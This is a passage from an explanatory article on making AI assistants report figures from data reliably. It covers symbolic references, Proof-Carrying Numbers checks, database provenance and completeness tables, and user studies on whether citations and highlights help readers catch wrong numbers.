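To isolate the effect of size, Hoang gave the assistant only the first rows of the results for each of six routes and asked for the afternoon departures every time. The rewriting model was right 83% of the time with 5 rows and 6% of the time with 100. Direct delivery was right in all 93 runs.

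When the model had the data, it rarely invented flights. It mostly returned real rows, but the wrong set. Asked to show 74 flights, it listed 55 without comment. The user then asked for the afternoon flights. There were 11, and the model listed 45.

Stronger models handled longer tables. GPT-4o mini broke down with fewer than 10 rows and Claude Haiku 4.5 somewhere between 10 and 25, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors up to 25 rows and still got half its replies right with 198. Today's best models can probably copy longer tables than any of these. But over the full set of conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72.0% right when it rewrote the tables, and it cost 12 times as much as direct delivery with the cheaper model.

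These results measure more than copying, since the rewriting model also had to pick out the afternoon flights. The answer key comes from the same filter software that direct delivery uses, so a bug in the filter would count only against the rewriting model. Hoang works for the company that runs the assistant.

Direct delivery changed which errors remained. Of its 26 failures, 22 came from wrong filter settings, the same kind of error as forgetting the condition on refunds. Direct delivery also made it easier to see when a flight search hadn't run, because the software showed an empty table, while the rewriting model made up a table with one or two flights on average.

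### Writing a field name instead of a number

Direct delivery suits a list of flights, but the manager asked a question and expects a sentence. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, have the model write the sentence and let software fill in the numbers. Their method, SymGen, gives the model the data in named fields. Wherever a value belongs, the model writes the name of the field. In simplified notation:

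```
The largest paid order in November
was {order_6.revenue} thousand dollars.
```

A parser (a program that reads text by fixed rules) then replaces the name with the value, 60. The model never types the 60, so it can't mistype it as 50. The software also keeps track of which field the number came from, so a reader who points at the 60 can see its source.

The model can write a calculation in the same way, such as `{order_3.revenue + order_5.revenue + order_6.revenue}`, and the parser computes it. On 200 math word problems with large numbers, GPT-4 got 75% right this way, compared with 64% when it did the arithmetic in its own text and 79.5% when it wrote Python programs.

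The model can still name the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged 99.77% correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. Adding the references afterward, by searching the text for each value in the data, produced only 35.40% correct references with GPT-3.5 and 46.10% with GPT-4.

Text matching does badly because the same number often appears in several places, as 30 does in the orders table. With SymGen, the model has to choose a field when it writes the sentence, and the words around the number help it choose.

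At 99.52% accuracy, some links are still wrong. If errors are independent, a summary with 50 references has about a 21% chance of containing at least one wrong link. But these models are old, and current ones probably do better.

SymGen can also introduce an error of its own when the model names a field that doesn't exist, because the parser then prints "undefined". This happened in up to 4% of outputs, depending on the model and task. Readers will at least notice this error, unlike a wrong digit. Weaker models also did worse when they had to use field names. On 32 questions about company finances, with three worked examples, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 91% of the time in ordinary text and 69% with field names. GPT-4 scored 87.5% both ways.

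Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a correct value can still be wrong. Each of these sentences would come out of the parser with the correct value for order 6:

- "North's largest order in November was 60 thousand dollars." Order 6 is from the South.
- "The largest refund in November was 60 thousand dollars." The customer paid for order 6 and kept it.
- "The largest order in November was 60 dollars." The column is in thousands.

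The link helps with the first two, because the reader can open the row and see "South" and "paid". It helps with the third only if the interface also shows the unit.

### Checking a number before it appears

A second option is to let the model type the number and have software check it before the reader sees it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) sets out rules for doing this. Solatorio argues in the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* that an ordinary citation isn't enough, because the source it names may contain a different number.

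The method starts with what Solatorio calls claims. A claim here is a record of one value from the data, not something the model asserts. It has seven parts:

c = ⟨ID, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

The reference value is v\*, its unit is u, and m holds other details such as the dataset version. Once a query has computed the manager's figure, the claim for it could be ⟨c1, net revenue, whole company, November, 140,000, dollars, orders file⟩.

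When the model uses the figure, it has to put the number in a tag that names the claim:

```
November revenue net of refunds was
$<claim id="c1">140,000</claim>.
```

The tag can also name a policy, which determines how closely the number must match. Let v be the number in the tag, converted to the claim's unit. There are four rules:

| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = v\* | 140,000 for 140,000 |
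| Rounded | v and v\* are equal after rounding both to d decimal places | 129% for 128.57%, with d = 0 |
| Alias | v × s = v\* for a permitted scale s | "140 thousand" for 140,000, with s = 1,000 |
| Tolerance | v differs from v\* by no more than δ or ρ times the size of v\*, whichever is larger, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 145,000" for 140,000, with δ = 0 and ρ = 5% |

A number that passes gets a "verified" mark, and one that fails gets a warning. A number without a tag gets no mark and counts as unverified, even if it is correct. Solatorio calls this design fail-closed because the software treats a number as unproven unless a check succeeds. The model can't add the mark itself by typing a check mark or the word "verified", because the software that displays the answer decides which numbers are marked.

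The right policy depends on the use. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses, one decimal place for economic growth, and words such as "about" for journalism.

A misleading number can pass under a loose policy. In Solatorio's main example, the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. If the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, a tagged 6% passes, because 5.7 rounds to 6. Yet the paper's introduction includes 6% in place of 5.7% among the errors the method should prevent.

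The rounding rule rounds both numbers, so a model could write 6.4% and still pass, since 6.4 also rounds to 6. Comparing the number in the tag with the rounded reference value would accept 6 and reject 6.4. The alias rule, as written, is also too loose. It doesn't require the word "thousand" to appear in the text, so "$140" could pass for $140,000. Software that applies the rule should check for the word too.

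A policy that requires an exact match can reject a correctly rounded number. In a demonstration, the data service returned growth of 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%, so the software displayed a warning.

### What the verified mark proves

Solatorio proves several properties of the method. The most important is soundness:

If the software marks a number as verified, the data contains a claim that the number matches under the policy.

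The software marks a number only when it has found a matching claim in the data. If it works as designed, a model can't get the mark for a number that matches nothing there.

The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. Suppose the model writes "North took in $140,000 net in November" and tags the number with c1, which is the total for the whole company. The number still matches and gets its mark, because the rules compare only the value and the unit, even though the claim also records the entity. In the growth demonstration, the model described the 5.69% as "projected", a word missing from the record it had received, and the check didn't detect that either.

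The theorem also doesn't show that the data is true or that the answer is complete. Solatorio acknowledges that the method guarantees agreement with a source, not truth, and warns that users may take the mark as approval of the whole answer.

A context checker like the one Alfaqeeh and colleagues built could cover part of this gap. The task would be easier here because the tag already identifies one claim, so the software would only have to check whether "North" fits "whole company".

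The paper reports no measurements. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged numbers with "reasonable recall", but gives no rate. The rate matters because untagged numbers get no mark, and people would soon learn to ignore the marks if answers were full of unmarked numbers.

The World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository has working code for the method in two programming languages and an example chat application. The bank's *Data AI Chatbot*, an open-source program for asking questions about statistics, offers the marks as an option. A version for the bank's own development indicators is called Data360 Chat.

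The chatbot's documentation introduces the marks under the heading "See which numbers you can trust", which invites the misunderstanding Solatorio warns about. It also defines "unverified" numbers as ones the model gave without support from the data. But under the method's rules, a number the model copies correctly but doesn't tag is also labeled "unverified".

### Figures that no cell contains

Solatorio limits the method to single values from a data source and leaves totals and ratios for later work. The manager's figure of 140 is a total, and no cell in the orders table contains it. The assistant has to determine which data the figure is based on before it can cite it properly.

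Database researchers have spent decades studying how to trace query results to their source data. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Where-provenance is the location in the source that a value came from, and why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists.

A simple lookup shows the difference. Suppose the manager asks for North's paid revenue in November:

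```
SELECT revenue FROM orders
WHERE month = 'Nov' AND region = 'North'
AND status = 'paid';
```

The result is 50. Its where-provenance is one cell, the revenue of order 3. Its why-provenance is the whole row, because the query would have returned nothing if the month, region or status had been different. A citation to the revenue cell alone lets the reader confirm that the table contains a 50, but the reader needs the other cells to confirm that this is North's paid revenue for November.

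The manager's $140,000 has no single location because it depends on the revenue in the rows for orders 3, 5 and 6. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) also covers how-provenance, which records how the source data were combined, in this case as $50,000 + $30,000 + $60,000.

A program can use such a record to test a citation. If the model reports $140,000 and cites only orders 3 and 5, the program adds up the cited rows, gets 80 and rejects the citation.

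Citing rows becomes impractical as the table grows. A total over a million orders would need a million links, which nobody will read. Citing the query, its result and the version of the data is more useful. A reader who knows SQL can judge the query from its text, and a program can rerun it and compare the results.

The version matters because data changes. If the customer returns order 5 in December and someone updates its status, the same query will return 110 for November. Without a date or a saved copy of the data, nobody could tell whether the model made a mistake or the table changed later.

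A citation doesn't have to list individual rows, because software can find them when someone asks. Database systems can record provenance while a query runs (the eager approach) or reconstruct it afterward from the query and the data (the lazy approach). For a million rows, the lazy approach saves a lot of storage, but it works only if the original data is still available.

### Rows that the figure leaves out

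A list of the rows behind a figure can't show that a row is missing. If the model leaves out order 6, reports $80,000 and cites orders 3 and 5, the cited rows add up to the reported figure, so the program that caught the incomplete citation above would accept this one.

To check completeness, the reader needs to see the filter and what it excluded. For the correct query, the assistant's software could show this:

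| Rows | Number | Revenue ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| Included: November, paid | 3 | 140 |
| Excluded: November, refunded | 1 | 20 |
| Excluded: October | 2 | 70 |
| Whole table | 6 | 230 |

The groups have to add up to the whole table, so a row can't disappear without affecting a count. If order 6 had the status "Paid" with a capital letter, and the database treated that as a different word, it would appear in its own group, labeled "Excluded: November, Paid". A manager who can't read SQL would probably find that odd. The table of groups would be about as short for six million orders, as long as the status column had only a few values.

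The same counts can expose a faulty join. Joining the shipments table made the database count order 6 twice, and the total came to 200 from four rows. November has only three paid orders, so the extra row would stand out.

When the excluded rows don't fall into a few groups, for example because the filter searches free text, a reader can check a random sample of them. If 1% of the excluded rows belonged in the total, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them about 63% of the time. The sample would usually miss a much smaller share of wrongly excluded rows, though a few very large orders among them could still distort the total.

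This method covers only the rows that reached the software. If a file service trims a long sheet first, the groups will still add up, so the assistant has to compare their total with the number of rows in the original file.

### A table of steps to cite

Law and colleagues, who reported the shopping cart example, built a system that records provenance as the model works. Instead of writing free-form code, the model uses three tools to add, change or delete parts of a reference table. Each row is a group of records, each column is a calculation, and each cell holds the result and the steps that produced it. The software does the calculations and records the steps.

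For the manager's question, the model would add a row for November orders, a filter for paid ones and a column for total revenue. The resulting cell might contain:

1. Keep the orders where the month is November. (4 orders)
2. Keep the orders where the status is "paid". (3 orders)
3. Add up the revenue. (140)

Every cell, and every value in it, has an identifier. The instructions tell the model to wrap each figure in its answer in a tag with the right identifier. When the reader points at the figure, a panel opens with the steps behind it. The drop from four orders to three shows that the filter removed one, but not which one.

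A tag can also contain a calculation. The 31.30% in the cart example isn't in any cell, so its tag subtracts one value from another. The panel highlights both values, shows the subtraction and makes clear that both are shares of all South African mobile visitors.

Software writes the steps, so they describe what ran, which a model's own explanation may not. But the model still types the figure and picks the identifier. If it typed 31.30% and tagged the wrong cell, the reader would have to notice that the panel didn't match the figure. An automatic comparison like Solatorio's would be a sensible addition, since the software already has both numbers.

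Law and colleagues also use the table to check existing text. A user pastes in statements about the data, and an agent builds a reference table to test them. If the user pastes in a statement that 10% of mobile visitors added an item, the software turns the 10% red and the panel shows 67.3%.

This approach limits the model to citing calculations that its tools offer. The system has nine, which were chosen with the help of one experienced analyst at an e-commerce company and suit records of website visits. A developer can add more. With SQL or Python, the model can calculate almost anything, but it is harder to explain where its numbers came from.

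### Text that depends on the data

Another approach makes both the words and the numbers in a sentence depend on the data. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses Fluid, a programming language that tracks which data each result came from. An author can replace part of a sentence with a small piece of Fluid code. When a reader points at the resulting text, the document highlights the data behind it.

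In the sentence "Net revenue rose to $140,000," code can produce "rose" by comparing November's 140 with October's 40. If November's figure were corrected to 30, the sentence would change to "fell to $30,000". SymGen's parser would let through a wrong direction next to a right number, but here that error can occur only if the code is wrong.

Few authors would write this code by hand, so the researchers had language models do it. One agent finds phrases that code could compute from the data, such as totals, averages, "largest" or "growing". Another writes code for a phrase, runs it and tries again if the result doesn't match the original text. The author then inspects the highlighted data and accepts or rejects the code. If the code keeps giving a different result, the original sentence may be wrong, and the author can replace it with the code's output.

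The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on descriptions of tables from scientific papers. The model wrote correct code 74.9% of the time when it could see the phrase it had to reproduce and 57.1% when it couldn't. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a chat assistant, which has no finished phrase to reproduce. Success also varied by type of phrase, from 97% for minimums and maximums to 20% for differences and zero for rankings. Newer models write much better code.

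The researchers haven't tried turning "around 50%" into code, though they expect it to be manageable. They expect more trouble with "significantly higher" and "sharply declining", because people disagree about what counts as significant or sharp.

Code can also produce the right text for the wrong reason. In one test, the model had to retrieve the running time of a system named LSTM. Its code looked up a different system, LSTM2, but still produced the expected text. The same could happen with the orders table, where orders 2 and 5 both brought in $30,000. A sentence about order 5 could take its number from order 2 and still show the correct amount.

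The researchers found such errors by changing the data and running the code again. If changing order 2 to 35 also changes the sentence about order 5, the code is reading the wrong row. Of 300 test runs, 121 had at least one error of this kind, although 42 of those still ended in success. The authoring tool doesn't yet run these tests, so an author has to look at the highlighted cell and notice that it belongs to another order.

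## Whether readers catch wrong figures

Readers still have to make the final check themselves when an assistant links to the data, shows its query or lists its steps. If an assistant reports $160,000 in net revenue and links the figure to the four November orders, the manager still has to notice the refund. Several experiments have tested whether people notice errors like this, and their results seem to conflict.

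Part of the reason is that they measure different things. Trust is an attitude, such as the manager's belief that the assistant's figures are usually right. Reliance is behavior, such as pasting $160,000 into a report. Accuracy of judgment is how often the manager accepts right figures and rejects wrong ones. A manager can distrust the assistant and still paste the figure because the report is due in ten minutes.

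### Why one accuracy score is not enough

If an assistant gets 95 of 100 figures right, a manager who accepts everything judges 95% of them correctly and catches no errors. In general, the share of correct judgments is

P = M × A + (1 − M) × R

where M is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, A is the share of right answers the reader accepts, and R is the share of wrong answers the reader rejects. When M is high, P depends almost entirely on A. A green tick beside every number would probably raise A, and so P could rise even if R fell to zero.

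An experiment therefore has to report A and R separately. Otherwise a design that encourages overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers, can look like an improvement. A rise in trust is also ambiguous, because trust helps when an answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

### Links that save time

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen, their method for letting software fill in the numbers, with 60 people from an online recruiting site. Each person checked four summaries of basketball games against a table of statistics. In two of the summaries, the numbers were linked to the table, and pointing at one showed the name of its field and highlighted its cell. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing a planted error, and people earned extra money for correct verdicts.

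People took about 20% less time per summary with links, averaging 1.98 minutes compared with 2.50 without. They found the task easier (4.14 against 3.63 on a five-point scale) and were slightly more confident in their verdicts (4.63 against 4.44), but they were no more likely to find the errors.

The way the researchers planted the errors may explain this. They replaced one field with another whose value was within 2 of the original. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37. Pointing at the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point percentage. The link led to a real cell with the same number as the text, so a reader who checked only that the numbers matched would have approved the error. To catch it, the reader had to compare the field's name with the sentence.

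The study could also easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a true difference of 10 percentage points, because it included so few flawed summaries. About half of the 240 summaries contained an error, roughly 60 with links and 60 without.

### Errors that the software has already marked

Law and colleagues, whose system shows the steps behind each figure, ran two experiments with people whose jobs involved data analysis. Each experiment had three groups of 30 people, who rated ten statements about visits to an online shop. One group saw only the statements. Another also saw Python code and its output, and the third saw a panel with the steps and results behind each statement. All the statements were right in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

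Participants rated how accurate each statement seemed, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The averages were:

| Statements | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Right, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, makes the differences easier to compare. It divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

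d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) ÷ √((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ 2)

Compared with no explanation, citations raised the ratings of right statements, and the published averages and standard deviations imply effect sizes of 1.8 in the first experiment and 2.4 in the second. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Citations also lowered the ratings of wrong statements, with an effect size of 3.5. Compared with code, citations lowered the ratings of wrong statements with an effect size of 1.8, while the differences on right statements could be due to chance.

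An effect of 3.5 is extraordinarily large, and the study's design explains it. For the citation group, the software marked each wrong claim in red, along with the conflict in the panel beside it. Participants could rate the statements well by looking at the colors, without having to find the errors themselves.

The experiment therefore shows that people believe a correct warning, but not what they do when a warning is missing. The marks in the experiment were always right, but in practice an AI agent decides which claims to mark, and it can miss a wrong one. A missed error would look like any other supported figure, and participants rated correct statements with citations almost as high as possible.

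The code group's ratings are better evidence of whether readers catch errors, because nothing on their screens pointed to the errors. They rated the wrong statements 0.03 on average, almost exactly the middle of the scale. That could mean everyone was unsure, or that some people spotted the errors and others believed the statements. Researchers can't tell which from ratings of perceived accuracy unless they also ask for a verdict and count how many errors each person caught.

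Some errors were also harder to find than others. One statement put the number of sessions from the United States at "over 2,000 times" the number from Colombia, when the code gave 1,844, so a reader could find the error by comparing two numbers. Another statement was about shoppers aged 45 to 70, but the code didn't filter by age, so a reader had to notice that the filter was missing.

Participants also rated the chatbot's overall reliability. In the second experiment, the average was 1.80 with code, 1.37 with no explanation and 0.77 with citations. Four of the ten statements were wrong, so the group with the least trust probably judged the chatbot most accurately. Participants who read code trusted the chatbot significantly more than those who saw the errors marked.

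### Highlights that make wrong answers more believable

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, asked people to judge answers right or wrong instead of rating them. Their method has a model highlight the key facts in a question and the matching phrases in its answer, so that readers can trace each fact to its source. They gave 63 students ten answers each, drawn from a pool of arithmetic and reading questions in which half the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and the others saw the same answers as plain text, with up to two minutes per answer.

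| | Highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students faster and more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. If the two groups were about the same size, chance probably doesn't explain that difference, but it could explain the smaller increase for right answers.

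The scoring may exaggerate the harm. Nguyen and colleagues counted a timeout as a verdict of "incorrect", so a student who ran out of time on a wrong answer was credited with catching the error. Students with plain text were slower and may have timed out more often, which would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

Two of the wrong answers that students accepted show how highlights can mislead. One question was how many field goals a football kicker made in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two, missed a third and answered "two". Both highlighted field goals were in the passage, just as orders 3 and 5 are both real paid orders in a November total that leaves out order 6. For the other question, the model used the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. A reader who traced those numbers back to the question would confirm them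 without checking the multiplication.

Nguyen and colleagues used the formula for P to estimate that highlights would raise the overall accuracy of students' judgments by about 3 points on 17 sets of test questions, because models answer most of those questions correctly. By the same formula, highlights raise overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

That estimate illustrates the weakness of a single score. For 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, the students' rates give these results:

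| Reader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 147 | 23 | 83.0% |
| With plain text | 201 | 14 | 78.5% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 50 | 95.0% |

The reader who checks nothing gets the best score. Highlights would prevent 54 needless rejections but let through 9 more wrong answers, so they are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In a report to investors, accepting a wrong figure probably does more harm than that. The table's results also depend on people checking as carefully when one answer in 20 is wrong as when half are, which is doubtful.

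### Citations that few people open

Much of the other evidence concerns general questions, where a citation leads to a web page instead of a cell. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either zero, one or five citations per answer. For a randomly chosen part of the groups that saw citations, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

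Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain from any citation was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance. Even the relevant citations were not the basis for the answer, because ChatGPT wrote it first and the software then searched Google for pages that matched it.

Ding and colleagues have only thin evidence for their claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they estimate that a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that a random one raised it by 0.27 points less. The effect of a random citation was therefore only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. They also treat about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, although one person's ratings tend to be alike, so all these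 results are less certain than they look.

The more useful finding for figures from data is that people rarely checked the citations. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, even though checking only meant moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. In the citation groups, 58% of people never checked any.

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Seeing the citations may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, on the theory that people stop monitoring someone they trust. People who checked a random citation didn't noticeably lose trust in the next few answers. The researchers didn't record whether the answers were right, so they can't tell whether the extra trust was a mistake.

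In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a made-up model called Theta. They controlled whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation (supporting details) and whether it came with clickable sources. Each participant saw every combination and gave their own answers after seeing Theta's, so the researchers could tell who had relied on it.

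| Addition | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | rose | rose |
| Sources | rose, but by less | fell |

With either addition, people were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When an answer was wrong, an explanation therefore made people more likely to be misled and less likely to ask the question that might have exposed the mistake.

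People relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that chatbots had produced naturally instead of adding them to answers at random, so those answers may also have differed in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that listing the amounts behind a total is a simple way to make errors easier to catch. If an assistant writes "$160,000, from paid orders of $50,000, $30,000 and $60,000", the manager can notice that the orders add up to $140,000 without opening the source data.

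### Confidence labels and exact percentages

Another option is to show readers an indicator of how much to trust an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a picture of one chatbot conversation about a physics problem, houseplant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, another indicator or no indicator.

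People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. In the wrong physics answer, the chatbot calculated acceleration by multiplying a force of 4 newtons by a mass of 2 kilograms instead of dividing. In the wrong medical answer, it gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Few people could have recognized the wrong dose from a picture of the answer alone, and they had no sources to open.

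The type of indicator made very little difference to the ratings, but the level of confidence it showed mattered somewhat more. Ratings averaged 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. This gap was similar for right and wrong answers, and about as large as the gap in ratings between them. A chatbot could therefore gain about as much credibility by expressing high confidence as by being correct.

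When Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and trust depended mostly on correctness. Trust fell most when the chatbot had been confident and wrong.

The same study gives some indirect evidence on whether precise numbers are more believable. Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more "exact". Yet in the experiment, people trusted answers with percentages least, slightly less than answers with labels (d = 0.13). One possible reason is that the low percentage was 30%, which may sound worse than "low confidence".

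These percentages described the chatbot's confidence, not the answer itself. Whether readers are more likely to believe "$159,870" than "$160,000" is a separate question. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same wrong total, rounded for one group and with extra digits for the other, and counting how many people in each group accept it.

### Doubts that leave the text unchanged

Making people more skeptical may not change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI answer about scientific papers into claims and matches them to evidence in the papers. It shows which claims have no support and, in red, which relevant claims the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with this interface and one with ordinary links to source sentences.

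Participants trusted the AI significantly less after using the detailed interface. But they edited the draft about as much with either interface and were about equally confident in the result. Many appreciated the breakdown, but it cluttered the screen. The instructions also suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the draft to avoid tiring work.

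The evidence that behavior didn't change is weaker than it sounds. With 26 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also measured editing by length-adjusted Levenshtein distance, which is based on the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Correcting $160,000 to $140,000 replaces only one character. In a 300-word draft, that would barely affect the score and would count far less than rewording a clumsy sentence, even though it might be the most important change anyone made.

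The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the interface. The people who rushed may have relied on the draft most, and any workplace would have people like them.

### Why the results differ

The clearest conflict is over wrong answers. Extra evidence made people reject more of them in some experiments and accept more in others.

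| Study | How readers reached the evidence | What the evidence showed | Effect on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | The panel was already open | The error, marked in red | Much lower ratings |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | They pointed at a number | The name of the wrong field | No clear change in errors caught |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The highlights were already visible | Facts that the answer had used | Readers accepted more |
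| Kim and colleagues, sources | They opened a web page | Information from outside the answer | Readers relied on fewer |

Much of the pattern depends on whether the evidence exposes the error. A red mark shows the error directly, and an independent source can contradict the answer. A field name exposes a misattribution only to someone who reads it. Highlights on the facts the model used can't expose a fact it left out. For the orders table, this suggests that a link to the rows will help readers catch the error in the $160,000 figure, because one of the rows is visibly marked "refunded". But a link may make an $80,000 total that omits order 6 more convincing, because the linked rows are correct.

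Whether people check sources also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues' participants had to give an answer of their own, so they had a reason to look at a source. Ding and colleagues' participants only had to rate their trust, and most of them didn't look. The two results are compatible because a source can help the people who open it and also increase trust among those who don't. Warren and colleagues note that people who checked sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment judged the answers better, though some overreliance remained.

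Requiring people to locate the error may have a similar effect. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study had to find the wrong step in each math solution, which may partly explain why interactive explanations helped them catch errors while highlights had the opposite effect.

The high share of errors in these experiments is a reason for caution, because people who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. Four in ten statements in Law and colleagues' second experiment were wrong, as were about half of the basketball summaries and half of the highlighted answers. If only one summary in 50 were wrong, someone checking at the speed of SymGen's users would spend about 99 minutes with links, or 125 without, for each flawed summary they came across, and most people would stop long before that. Links could still help people catch more errors if they used the time saved to check more summaries,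 but everyone in SymGen's study checked four, however quickly they worked.
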